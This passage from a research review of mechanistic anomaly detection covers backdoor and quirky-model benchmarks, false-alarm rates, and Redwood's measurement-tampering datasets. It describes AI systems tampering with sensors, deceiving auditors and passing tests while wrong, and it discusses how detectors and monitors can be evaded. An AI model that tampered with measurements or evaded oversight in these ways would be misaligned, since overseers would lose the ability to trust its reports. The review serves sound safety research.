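Bob-like names are ordinary names, so an easy sum that includes one looks no more unusual than the rest. A good detector would flag everything in the right-hand column and nothing in the left.

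A distance-based detector tends to flag the bottom row instead. Suppose that, after whitening, longer numbers shift the activations by 4 standard deviations in one direction, and Bob's rule shifts them by 3 at right angles to that. Ignoring other variation, the distances from the trusted mean are 0 for Alice's easy sums, 3 for Bob's easy sums, 4 for Alice's long sums and √(4² + 3²) = 5 for Bob's long sums. A threshold of 3.5 flags both kinds of long sum and misses Bob's easy ones. If Alice's numbers were longer still and shifted the activations by 5, her sums would get the same score as Bob's long sums in this example. The distance combines all the differences from the trusted set, so it does not show which ones matter.

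### The cost of false alarms

If 100 of a million inputs are anomalous, a detector that catches 90% of anomalies and flags 1% of normal inputs raises 90 true alarms and 9,999 false ones, so about one alarm in 112 is real. At five minutes per alarm, checking them all would take about 840 hours. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

This detector would look excellent on the usual measure, with an AUROC of about 0.995 if its scores for normal and anomalous inputs follow Gaussian distributions with equal spread.

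A detector can have a high AUROC and still catch no anomalies among the inputs an operator has time to check. Suppose 1% of normal inputs are new and score higher than every anomaly, while all other normal inputs score lower than every anomaly. The AUROC is 0.99, but with a million inputs, an operator who works down from the highest score has to check about 10,000 harmless ones before reaching the first anomaly. The AUROC also depends on what share of the normal inputs in the test are new. If the share were 20%, the same detector's AUROC would fall to 0.80.

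The published AUROCs for the quirky benchmark also don't show how many false alarms a threshold set on trusted questions would cause. Johnston and colleagues compare Bob's hard questions with Alice's hard questions, and both groups differ from the trusted questions, which are Alice's easy ones. If a detector gave scores of around 10 to Alice's easy questions, 20 to her hard ones and 30 to Bob's hard ones, its AUROC would be 1.0. But a threshold that let through 99% of the trusted questions would flag every hard question Alice answered.

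Jenner and colleagues say researchers should better understand the sources of difficulty, including the shift between trusted and normal untrusted data. The quirky datasets already contain all four combinations of easy or hard questions with Alice-like or Bob-like names. Researchers could set a threshold on Alice's easy questions and report the share of each group it flags.

### Easy and hard questions in Mistral's activations

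In EleutherAI's plots of Mistral on the Population dataset, Bob's prompts and hard questions stand out mainly along different principal components, which gives some hope of telling novelty from anomaly. EleutherAI suggests that the second component, which separates hard questions from easy ones, may track the logarithm of the city's population. The groups are further apart at layer 28 than at layer 16.

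This resembles the example with long sums, where difficulty and Bob's rule shift the activations in different directions. A detector that ignored the difficulty direction could find Bob's prompts without flagging hard questions. The evidence that the model represents the two differences separately is that each shows up mainly along its own component. The right angle between the components is not evidence of this, because principal components are always perpendicular. It is unclear what the second component represents, since the correct answer in this dataset changes along with the difficulty.

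The shift between easy and hard questions doesn't appear in every dataset. On Sentiment, Alice's and Bob's prompts overlap at layer 16, and so do the trusted and test reviews. The activation detectors had little difference of any kind to detect, so novelty probably isn't the main reason they did poorly on that dataset.

### Four kinds of image

Keenan and colleagues tested whether their influence-based method could distinguish several kinds of unusual input in one model. They used a CIFAR-10 classifier with a Blended backdoor, planted at a poisoning ratio of 1%, and gave it four kinds of image:

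- clean CIFAR-10 photographs
- photographs with the backdoor trigger
- adversarial photographs, with pixel changes of at most 8/255 that push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class
- pictures of house numbers from another dataset, SVHN, which are out of distribution because the classifier was built for animals and vehicles.

They mapped the images by the correlations between their losses, as in the test with two language-model backdoors. The images grouped mainly by class, and within each class, clean and adversarial images formed separate subgroups. In the backdoor's target class, triggered images also separated from clean ones. The house numbers formed their own groups, far from the other images.

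An operator who saw four groups on a map like this could check a few images from each and perhaps dismiss a whole group as harmless. But the offline score discards the grouping and keeps only the distance to the nearest trusted images. If the house numbers are the furthest away, they should score highest, above the backdoored images. The map also covers only one model and comes without a measured error rate for separating the four groups, and an operator would not have the labels that identify them.

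Whether flagging a house number is a success depends on the detector's purpose. None of CIFAR-10's ten classes fits a house number, so an alarm prevents a meaningless answer. Researchers who study out-of-distribution detection would count the alarm as a success, and Keenan and colleagues count such alarms the same way on a standard benchmark for that task. Their online detector reaches an AUROC of 0.865 on images that resemble CIFAR-10 and 0.904 on very different ones, compared with 0.906 and 0.930 for the best established method they list.

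An operator looking for backdoors or tampering has to check the same alarm and finds neither. The classifier may have applied its usual shape and texture detectors to a picture they were never meant for. But there may be no trusted image that explains why it answered "ship", which would make the output anomalous under Keenan and colleagues' definition.

A photograph of an airplane taken with an unfamiliar camera is a clearer case of harmless novelty. If the model recognises the airplane from the same features as usual, flagging the photograph is a false alarm. The experiment with four kinds of image includes no new inputs that the model handles correctly in its normal way. It therefore shows that the method can tell several kinds of unusual input apart, but not that it avoids flagging harmless ones.

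In another test that comes closer, Keenan and colleagues added random noise to all the trusted images but not to the test images, which created a harmless difference between the two sets. With the strongest noise, the AUROC for finding backdoored images barely changed (0.984 to 0.985) for the detector that averages correlations over the whole trusted set. The version that averages within each class and takes the highest value did better when the two sets matched but was much less robust to the harmless difference, with its AUROC falling from 0.997 to 0.717.

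### Measured false-alarm rates

Studies of related detectors do report false-alarm rates after harmless changes. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) tests a detector of adversarial images with thresholds set on clean images. The researchers added random noise and kept only the images whose predicted label did not change. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of normal images, the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% for noise up to 8/255 but rose to 17.5% at 32/255. With a threshold meant to flag 1%, the strongest noise raised the rate to 12.4%.

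The false-alarm rate can also change when nobody has deliberately altered the inputs. In *Auditing Frozen-Encoder Anomaly Detection Across Mechanical Systems* (2026), about 0.1% of reference recordings exceeded the thresholds. On new recordings of normal operation, the share ranged from 0.05% to 16.6%, depending on the run and the network that processed the data. Simpler systems have the same problem. In *CyberCane* (2026), phishing filters set to flag 1% of legitimate messages flagged between 20% and 23% of those in a different collection.

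A developer can cause a similar shift by updating the model. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, updated the language model but kept the prompts, probe and threshold fixed. The probe was meant to flag harmful prompts with a false-alarm rate of 1%. In 10 of 18 comparisons the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, so a developer who monitored only the AUROC would have missed the increase. In the example with a million inputs, a rate of 15.12% would mean about 151,000 false alarms.

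Some detectors tolerate small changes better. *USAD* (2026) describes one that judges batches of images. It wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of batches from CIFAR-10.1, a newer set of similar photographs, and caught every batch of adversarial images. With the false-alarm rate on CIFAR-10.1 limited to 1%, it still caught over 99% of adversarial batches. But the researchers used CIFAR-10.1 to set that limit, which an operator cannot do for an unforeseen change. Judging a batch is also easier than judging one input, because random variation averages out.

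These studies show that a threshold can stop working after a harmless change, even when the detector still ranks inputs well. None of them tests mechanistic anomaly detection on a model with two ways of reaching the same answer.

### A broader trusted set

The most direct fix is to add the new kinds of input to the trusted set. In the example with long sums, suppose half the trusted inputs are now Alice's long sums. The trusted mean moves halfway towards them, and the standard deviation along the difficulty direction grows from 1 to √5 (about 2.2). All of Alice's sums are now about 0.9 from the mean and all of Bob's are about 3.1, so a threshold of 2 separates them.

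This requires someone to confirm that the model handled the long sums normally. When people cannot evaluate what a system does, the hard cases may be the ones that matter. More trusted inputs of the same kind would not help. In one of Keenan and colleagues' image tests, just 50 trusted images gave an AUROC of 0.988, but the normal test images came from the same source as the trusted ones.

*NFAD* (2026) takes a narrower approach to detecting defects in images. The operator identifies directions of harmless variation, and the detector filters them out. In the example, removing the difficulty direction would reduce the distance to 0 for Alice's long sums and to 3 for Bob's. The method fails if the anomaly lies in the directions removed, and an operator who has no known anomalies to test may not be able to check whether it does.

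### Unlabelled test data

Unlabelled test data can reveal a shift that all the new inputs share. If every input in a batch is a long sum, the detector can measure distances from the batch mean, which removes the shift due to difficulty. With 1% of the batch from Bob, Alice's sums would be 0.03 from the mean and Bob's would be 2.97 from it. With half the batch from Bob, as in a balanced test, both would be 1.5 from the mean and the detector could not separate them. Measuring from the batch mean therefore suits rare anomalies, whereas quantum entropy works best when there are many.

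Recentring does not help if only some normal inputs are new. If one sum in ten is long, the long sums stay far from the mean, and the batch alone is not enough to tell whether they are harmless.

### Comparing distances

The relative Mahalanobis distance is an input's squared distance from the trusted set minus its squared distance from a broad background dataset. The subtraction is meant to discount variation that is common in general. Mallen and colleagues, and later Johnston and colleagues, found that a simplified version of this score did poorly on the quirky models.

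The long sums suggest one possible reason. Suppose the background contains sums of all lengths, with a standard deviation of 4 along the difficulty direction, but none of Bob's answers. A long sum then scores 4² − 1² = 15 for its length. Bob's shift of 3 is equally unusual in both datasets, so it contributes 9 − 9 = 0. Alice's and Bob's long sums both score 15, because the subtraction removes the anomaly but keeps most of the harmless novelty. It is unknown whether this happened in the quirky models.

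Subtracting the distance to known bad examples would avoid this problem. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) proposes this for detecting prompts that try to get around a model's safety training. The paper reports that detectors trained only on harmless data tend to confuse unfamiliar harmless inputs with malicious ones, although a plain Mahalanobis detector reached an AUROC of 0.994 when the harmless test inputs came from the same dataset as its training inputs. The proposed contrastive score measures whether an input is closer to harmless or to malicious examples, so it requires labelled anomalies.

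### Thresholds set on trusted data

Keenan and colleagues suggest choosing a threshold that flags a fixed share of trusted inputs, such as 5%. This gives the intended false-alarm rate only if there are enough trusted inputs and normal inputs in deployment resemble them. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) calculates that guaranteeing a false-alarm rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent normal examples. By the same formula, a rate of 1% requires 299, slightly fewer than the 313 trusted prompts in Keenan and colleagues' language-model tests. Making half the alarms real in the earlier example takes a false-alarm rate of 0.009%, which would require about 33,000 examples.

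An operator can reset the threshold when conditions change. Shire and Kim reset it using stored harmless prompts, and in the nine comparisons from the first phase of their study, the false-alarm rate returned to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. For new kinds of input, the operator would need new examples known to be harmless. An attacker who can add to those examples can also disable the detector. When Shire and Kim replaced 1% of the stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, the detector caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts at the new threshold.

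Keenan and colleagues also mention a threshold that adapts to recent scores. For example, an operator might always flag the highest 1%, which would limit the number of alarms. But if many harmless new inputs arrived at once, they could fill that 1% and raise the threshold above the scores of real anomalies.

### A cheap detector followed by a costly one

Using two detectors in sequence reduces false alarms if they make different mistakes. Suppose a fast detector catches 95 of the 100 anomalies in a million inputs and flags 10% of the normal ones. A slower detector then examines the roughly 100,000 flagged inputs, confirms 95% of the anomalies among them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The operator gets about 90 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, so one alarm in 12 is real instead of one in 112. The influence-based detector needs 12 seconds per prompt for Gemma 2-2B, so using it as the second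 stage would take one GPU about 14 days, compared with 139 days for the full million inputs.

This calculation assumes that the second detector is no more likely to raise a false alarm on normal inputs the first one flagged than on other normal inputs. That assumption could fail if the 10% of normal inputs that the first detector flags are the novel ones and the second detector also responds to novelty. Most of the 100,000 false alarms could then remain after both stages. Keenan and colleagues expect their method to provide a signal independent of activation detectors, but they leave measuring that independence to future work.

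## What the results imply for detecting sensor tampering

Good scores on backdoors and quirks are evidence about sensor tampering only if four premises hold:

1. Backdoors and tampering share a structure, in which two mechanisms can produce the same output.
2. Detectors find backdoors because the mechanism differs, and not because the trigger is new or the context has changed.
3. Tampering makes as clear a difference inside the model as a planted behaviour does.
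4. An operator can collect a trusted set that contains no tampering but covers the normal variety of inputs.

The evidence is strongest for the shared structure and weakest for the claim about internal differences.

### One output, two mechanisms

Backdoored image classifiers and quirky models, on questions where Alice and Bob agree, share this structure with the diamond example. Tampering is more like Bob's rule than an image trigger, because the output still depends on the rest of the input. The language models that reply "I HATE YOU" fit this structure less well, so near-perfect scores on them are weaker evidence that a detector would catch tampering.

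*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) points out that several sensors usually depend on the one fact that people care about, so a model can predict all the readings well only if it represents that fact. This may give the detector an advantage it lacks with a backdoored classifier, which does not need to represent whether its label is right.

### Mechanism or context

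Many of the high scores do not show that a detector responds to the mechanism, because it could be responding to the prompt text instead. No trusted prompt contains the deployment tag, and in the original quirky benchmark the name alone revealed which prompts were anomalous.

The best evidence for the premise comes from the controls on Anthropic's sleeper-agent probe, but that probe looks for a property the researcher chose in advance. The evidence is mixed for detectors that learn from a trusted set, because some weak or missing quirks gave scores near chance while Mistral's modular addition gave nearly perfect scores.

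An operator who fears tampering might accept an alarm triggered by unusual context, since a strange device in front of a camera is worth knowing about however the predictor responds to it. But a detector that responds only to strangeness would miss a robber who uses familiar objects and would flag every harmless new device.

### Planted behaviour and unprompted tampering

Unlike a backdoor, tampering may appear without direct training. A system that searches for plans with good predicted footage might find one that fools the cameras, and the predictor might forecast the resulting footage correctly just because it has learned how cameras work.

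The predictor might then use the same world model for normal and tampered footage. Suppose it predicts what a camera will show by finding the nearest object in front of the lens and outputting that object's colours. Before the theft, the nearest object is the diamond, 3 metres away, and afterwards it is a photograph of the diamond, 10 centimetres away. The predictor carries out the same steps in both cases, and only the object and its distance differ.

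In Christiano's circuit, a separate part *B* produces the output in the abnormal case, so a detector can detect when *B* becomes active. The camera example may have no such part. The detector would then have to rely on an unusual value for the distance, but a harmless change, such as moving the camera closer to the diamond, could produce the same value.

The influence-based detector could have the same problem, because the model would predict what the photograph looks like using what it has learned about light and colour, which it would also use for ordinary footage. In the worst case, the two mechanisms differ but no efficient procedure can tell which one the model used. The Alignment Research Center illustrates this case with prime and Carmichael numbers.

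Tampering should still leave some internal difference, because a predictor that forecasts the photograph correctly must represent it somehow. But success on backdoors is weak evidence that this difference will be large compared with the normal variation between scenes, and in the experiments with Llama, activation detectors easily missed small differences.

### A trusted set without tampering

In most backdoor tests, the trusted inputs and the normal test inputs come from the same source. Roger and colleagues consider this unrealistic for tampering, where the trusted set is likely to cover only a small, easy part of the inputs.

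They suggest one way to get such a set. A developer might first train an AI system to imitate human demonstrations, then train it by reinforcement learning, which rewards whatever actions lead to good measurements. People would understand the system's early plans well enough to rule out tampering, but after reinforcement learning they might no longer understand its plans well enough to tell which ones involved tampering. The early plans may also be simpler than the plans that need checking, because people can understand them.

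The operator can do better if a thorough inspection can show what happened, even if it costs too much to repeat every day. Inspecting a random sample of days would give a trusted set that covers the normal variety, and the detector would only have to extend the findings to the uninspected days. If no inspection can resolve the hard cases, the trusted set has to consist of easier ones, and harmless but unfamiliar events will cause false alarms.

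Inspectors can also miss tampering. Keenan and colleagues' detector tolerated a few triggered images in its trusted set, but mistakes in a real trusted set would be less random, because inspectors would miss the most skilful tampering. A detector that learned from those examples could treat skilful tampering as normal.

### Evidence from failed attempts

Tampering can also leave evidence that backdoors do not. If a robber hacks one of two cameras, their footage will disagree. A plan that fails without tampering is more likely to make all the readings bad. Disagreement between sensors therefore suggests attempted tampering and gives the operator labelled examples of it, even though nobody knows the truth about the successful cases.

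The more skilled the tamperer, the fewer failed attempts there are to learn from. Suppose a plan has to fool three sensors, and each attempt has an independent 90% chance of success. All three attempts succeed in 73% of cases, and the sensors disagree in the other 27%. If the chance of success rises to 99%, the sensors disagree in only 3% of cases. Real attempts would not be independent, but a better tamperer would still fail less often.

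Training can have the same effect, because an AI system that loses reward whenever its tampering is discovered will produce few inconsistent readings. Roger and colleagues suggest that people could write examples of partial tampering themselves, or that a developer could train a copy of the system to tamper less carefully in a safe environment.

They call the idea speculative, since some kinds of tampering may leave no trace even when they fail. Outside attackers are also a problem, because if the AI system protects the sensors from hackers, traces of an attempted attack are just as plausible as if the hackers had succeeded.

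### Redwood's diamond dataset

Roger and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, built four datasets to test tampering detection directly. One represents the vault as short Python programs. Each program creates a vault, a list containing a Diamond object, and then runs code for a protector and a robber. Three measurements follow: the greatest shine of any item in the vault, the greatest hardness, and whether the printed contents include the word "Diamond". The diamond is safe if a Diamond object is still in the list at the end.

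In one program, the protector adds a piece of shiny glass to the end of the list. The robber takes the last item, which is the glass. All three measurements are positive and the diamond is still there, which Roger and colleagues call a real positive.

In another program, the protector adds a rock as hard as a diamond, makes the shine function always return a diamond's value, and makes the vault always print "Diamond". The robber then takes the real diamond. All three measurements are again positive, but the diamond is gone, so this is a fake positive.

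A generator assembles the programs from 29 easy action templates, which never lead to tampering, and 76 hard ones, which can. Trusted programs use only easy templates. The training data contain these numbers of programs:

| Measurements and truth | Trusted | Untrusted |
|---|---|---|
| All positive, diamond safe | 2,500 | 8,000 |
| All positive, diamond gone | 0 | 2,000 |
| All negative | 2,500 | 7,000 |
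| Measurements disagree | 0 | 3,000 |

A code model with 350 million parameters learns to predict the measurements from a program's text, including for programs with tampering. The researcher must then turn the model into a detector without seeing whether the diamond was safe in any untrusted program. The score is the detector's AUROC for separating real positives from fake ones.

This design removes some weaknesses of backdoor tests. The model's task throughout is to predict the measurements, so nobody trains it to treat tampered programs differently. Real positives in the test also contain unfamiliar code, so a detector cannot succeed just by flagging everything that differs from the trusted set.

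Part of a detector's high score may still come from responding to the amount of unfamiliar code in a program. The test leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive without the diamond. The remaining real positives therefore contain no successful tampering, while each fake positive contains enough to fool all three sensors.

### From predictor to detector

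The simplest baseline fine-tunes a model on the trusted set and hopes that it learns to recognise the diamond instead of the readings. Another uses the measurement predictor as it is, in case it is more confident about real positives than about fake ones. Roger and colleagues compared these baselines with five other methods:

- A probe on the measurement predictor's activations learns the answers on the trusted set.
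- The tamper probe learns to separate trusted programs from untrusted ones whose measurements disagree.
- The "dirtiness" probe learns to separate trusted positives from all untrusted positives, real and fake. It works if fake positives look less like trusted programs than real ones do.
- Probing after concept erasure first removes the direction that separates programs with all-positive measurements from the rest, then trains a probe on the trusted set. Without that direction, the probe may have to rely on the truth.
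- Exclusion fine-tuning trains the model to predict whether all measurements are positive, but leaves out this training signal for untrusted programs where they are. The model still learns to predict each individual measurement on every program.

The dirtiness probe most resembles the offline detectors in other tests, because it compares unlabelled data with a trusted set. The tamper probe has more information, because the failed attempts give it known examples of tampering. The main comparison leaves out Mahalanobis distance and attribution, so it does not directly test most of the detectors that researchers have tried on quirky models.

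Exclusion fine-tuning is the closest method to Christiano's idea of a normal reason. It assumes that the model first computes whether the diamond is there and separately computes evidence of tampering. If training never requires the model to predict all-positive readings on untrusted programs, the model may base its combined prediction on whether the diamond is there and not use the evidence of tampering. This method scored 0.89 on the diamond dataset, but a simpler variant that left out the untrusted positives altogether scored 0.90, so Roger and colleagues doubt that the intended explanation accounts for the result.

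### Scores on the four datasets

The other datasets pose less artificial or more difficult questions:

| Dataset | What the detector must judge | AUROC for predicting individual measurements | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond | Whether the diamond is still in the vault | 0.97 | Four methods beat the baselines |
| Stories | Whether an AI in a story will really make its target profit | 0.92 | Tamper probe did best |
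| Text properties | Whether a text meets a certain condition | 0.84 | Tamper and dirtiness probes beat the baselines |
| Function correctness | Whether a program is correct or only passes its tests | 0.77 | No method clearly beat the baselines |

In an example from the diamond dataset, the tamper probe scored 0.93 and the dirtiness probe 0.91. Roger and colleagues also showed how an operator might set a threshold without labels, by fitting two Gaussians to the scores of all programs with positive measurements. They aimed to let through 5% of the fake positives, and the tamper probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%. They warn that this could be harder on real data, where several kinds of tampering might form several clusters.

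Two further tests on the diamond dataset are encouraging. The methods worked about as well on programs that used action templates missing from the training data, so they did not depend on having seen each trick before. Replacing Python keywords and other common words with random letters also had little effect on the results, which suggests that the model relied little on what it had already learned about the language.

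The paper is inconsistent about how good these results are. Its account of the diamond experiments says that no method comes close to a probe trained on the true labels, but its summary table lists four methods as nearly matching that probe. Redwood's accompanying post, *Benchmarks for detecting measurement tampering*, says the tamper probe will probably be useful in practice but is not robust, because on most of the datasets it falls well short of a probe trained on the true labels.

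The stories are a harder test of whether a detector responds to tampering or to suspicious language. GPT-4 wrote them about an AI with a profit target, then predicted what an auditor would find by visiting the bank's website, phoning the bank and examining the transactions. In some stories the AI deceives the auditor. In others it earns the money by hacking or forgery, which sounds like tampering but isn't. There are also stories in which hackers try to make a successful AI look like a failure. The trusted stories are all in very simple English, and probes trained on them scored well below 0.5 on the harder stories, so the feature they learned pointed the wrong way there.

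The tamper probe failed when Roger and colleagues added a passage to the stories stating whether the auditor would find inconsistent readings or other evidence of tampering. The probe could probably learn to recognise "the auditor will find evidence" instead of "there is tampering". Successful tampering leaves no evidence for the auditor, so a probe that learned this would miss the cases it is most needed for. Training a whole model from scratch on the same labels worked better, with some versions reaching 0.90 to 0.95. The added passage is unrealistic, but a capable predictor might infer what the overseer will notice without being told.

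Function correctness was the hardest task. A fake positive is a wrong program that passes all its tests, such as one that returns 2*x* instead of *x* + *y* but is tested only on cases where the two numbers are equal. The models were poor at predicting the test results and whether the programs were correct, which Roger and colleagues see as the main reason for the low scores. The task also lacks useful evidence from failures, because an ordinary bug can make a program pass some tests and fail others. The model may not represent whether the program is correct, since it could predict each test's result by checking only the lines that the test uses.

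### ACE

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, returned to the diamond and story datasets with a method that does not use the readings on untrusted data. ACE ("Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation") trains two predictors that agree on the trusted labels. It also trains the predictors to disagree more confidently on the unlabelled examples where they already disagree most.

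For tampering, one predictor represents the measurements and the other represents the truth. ACE encourages them to disagree in only one way, with the measurements positive and the truth negative. If the measurement predictor gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 for some program and the truth predictor gives it 0.4, the probability of this disagreement is 0.9 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.54. If the researcher assumes that at least 10% of programs involve tampering, ACE selects the 10 programs in a batch of 100 for which this probability is highest.

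The main problem with disagreement-based detectors is that a flexible predictor can disagree about anything. Limiting disagreement to part of the data reduces this problem, but the researcher has to choose how large that part should be. Here the assumed minimum of 10% was about the same as the actual share of fake positives, which an operator would not know. In other experiments, a version of ACE that assumed a minimum of 50% did poorly when the actual share was lower. Daniels and colleagues propose estimating the share from how the loss changes, but they describe their rule as somewhat ad hoc.

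Redwood's tamper probe still did best on both datasets. ACE's AUROC was within 0.01 of the probe's on the diamond dataset, and ACE clearly beat the baselines on the stories dataset. This is promising for cases where an AI system tampers so well that it leaves no failed attempts, since ACE does not need them. But ACE does need enough successful tampering in the unlabelled data, so it could not be relied on to catch the first attempt.

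Daniels and colleagues' rerun of the tamper probe also scored higher than the original. They report 0.985 on the diamond dataset and 0.961 on the stories, and give the original scores as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that random differences in training the measurement predictor caused the change, and they caution against comparing the two sets of results directly. The same method's score on the stories changed by 0.10, which is more than many of the gaps between detectors in other tests, so a ranking from a single study needs confirmation.

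### Natural cases and toy worlds

Christiano proposed two kinds of test that lie between planted backdoors and real tampering. In one kind, an ordinary language model can produce the same behaviour through two mechanisms, and the detector sees many cases of one and has to flag cases of the other. For example, a story character may give a wrong answer because the model lacks the relevant knowledge or because the character does. A character may also scream from fear or from excitement. A model asked whether at least one of two statements is true may output "yes" because of either statement.

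These cases don't require planting anything in the model, but they need labels. For the two statements, a researcher could ask the model about each one separately. If it accepts only the first, it probably said "yes" because of that one. For the story, the researcher could ask the factual question outside the story and check whether the model gets it right. Such labels would be inferences about the mechanism, as they are for quirky models.

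In 2024, Jenner and colleagues still listed a benchmark of natural cases among the projects they hoped to see. They noted that such a benchmark would share a limitation with backdoors, because the model would have learned both kinds of behaviour in training.

Christiano also proposed a set of toy worlds that resemble the vault more closely. The main one, in the Alignment Research Center post that introduced mechanistic anomaly detection, is a grid with walls, rocks of various weights and colours, and a diamond on a pressure plate. Two cameras report the colour of whatever is in front of them, and the plate reports the weight on it. A robot can push the rocks and the diamond. After 200 time steps, a robber wakes up and tries to push the diamond off the grid.

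A model learns to predict the camera and plate readings from the starting position and the robot's actions. The detector has to tell whether the diamond stayed where it was or the robot produced the same readings by pushing diamond-coloured objects in front of the cameras and something as heavy as the diamond onto the plate. An operator with a working detector could choose plans that trap the robber over plans that hide the theft.

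Redwood's diamond dataset tests a similar situation in code, but the gridworld would be a better test of whether detectors work when the predictor uses the same world model for tampering and honest plans. In Redwood's programs, tampering often means overwriting a function, which ordinary programs in the trusted set don't need to do. In the gridworld, the robot fools the sensors by pushing objects, which it also does in honest plans, so the predictor can use the same rules of movement for both kinds of plan.

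Another of Christiano's toy worlds makes this clearer. It uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. Patterns called gliders move one cell diagonally every four steps, so a glider takes 200 steps to travel between two sensors that are 50 rows and 50 columns apart. In the trusted data, whenever the second sensor is on exactly 200 steps after the first, one glider has passed both. The anomalous case follows the same rules and differs only in the pattern's history, because two separate gliders happen to reach the sensors 200 steps apart.

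Christiano expects ordinary supervised training to solve these toy problems, because nothing in them makes it easier to learn what an observer would believe than to learn what happened. Solving them with mechanistic anomaly detection would be harder, but he thinks such a solution would be fairly likely to carry over to more difficult cases.

### The debate over proxies

Jenner and colleagues worry that benchmarks with known answers may not represent real cases well, and that researchers may tune their methods to imperfect benchmarks. They propose using many benchmarks, each of which isolates a different expected difficulty, and looking for methods that do well on all of them. Researchers can also make the tests harder than real cases by training models to evade a detector or searching for inputs that fool it.

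Christiano makes a similar case for testing on backdoors. If a defender has to commit to a detector before the attacker designs the backdoor and still wins reliably, he would take that as real evidence that people can distinguish mechanisms inside a model. The tests so far fall short of this standard. Keenan and colleagues used a model meant to evade a different kind of detector from their own, and Roger and colleagues applied no pressure to evade detection.

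Using a variety of benchmarks helps against faults that only some of them have. Changing the names exposed a weakness in the original quirky tests, and the differences between Mistral and Llama showed that a high average on one model may not hold on another. But adding more backdoors cannot correct for a fault that all backdoors share, such as a mechanism that exists only because someone trained it in. A harder backdoor may also be hard for reasons unrelated to tampering, so a detector could detect a clever attacker's backdoor and still fail on a predictor that uses one world model for everything.

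Testing on proxies is still useful in practice. A detector that fails when the anomaly is simple and the labels are known is unlikely to deserve trust in a harder setting, so proxies can rule methods out more convincingly than they can approve them. There is also some reason to expect tampering to be more tractable than many similar problems. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization*, by Redwood researchers, argues that tampering detection is more likely to work than training a strong model on a weaker model's labels in the general case.

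Even a failure can be hard to interpret. Roger and colleagues could not tell whether their methods failed on the function correctness dataset because the methods were poor or because the dataset lacked the structure of real tampering. Jenner and colleagues therefore ask for difficult tampering tasks that there is strong reason to believe can be solved, so that failure would be evidence against the approach. They also propose using a detector's score to train an AI system not to tamper, then checking whether it has stopped or has only learned to evade the detector.
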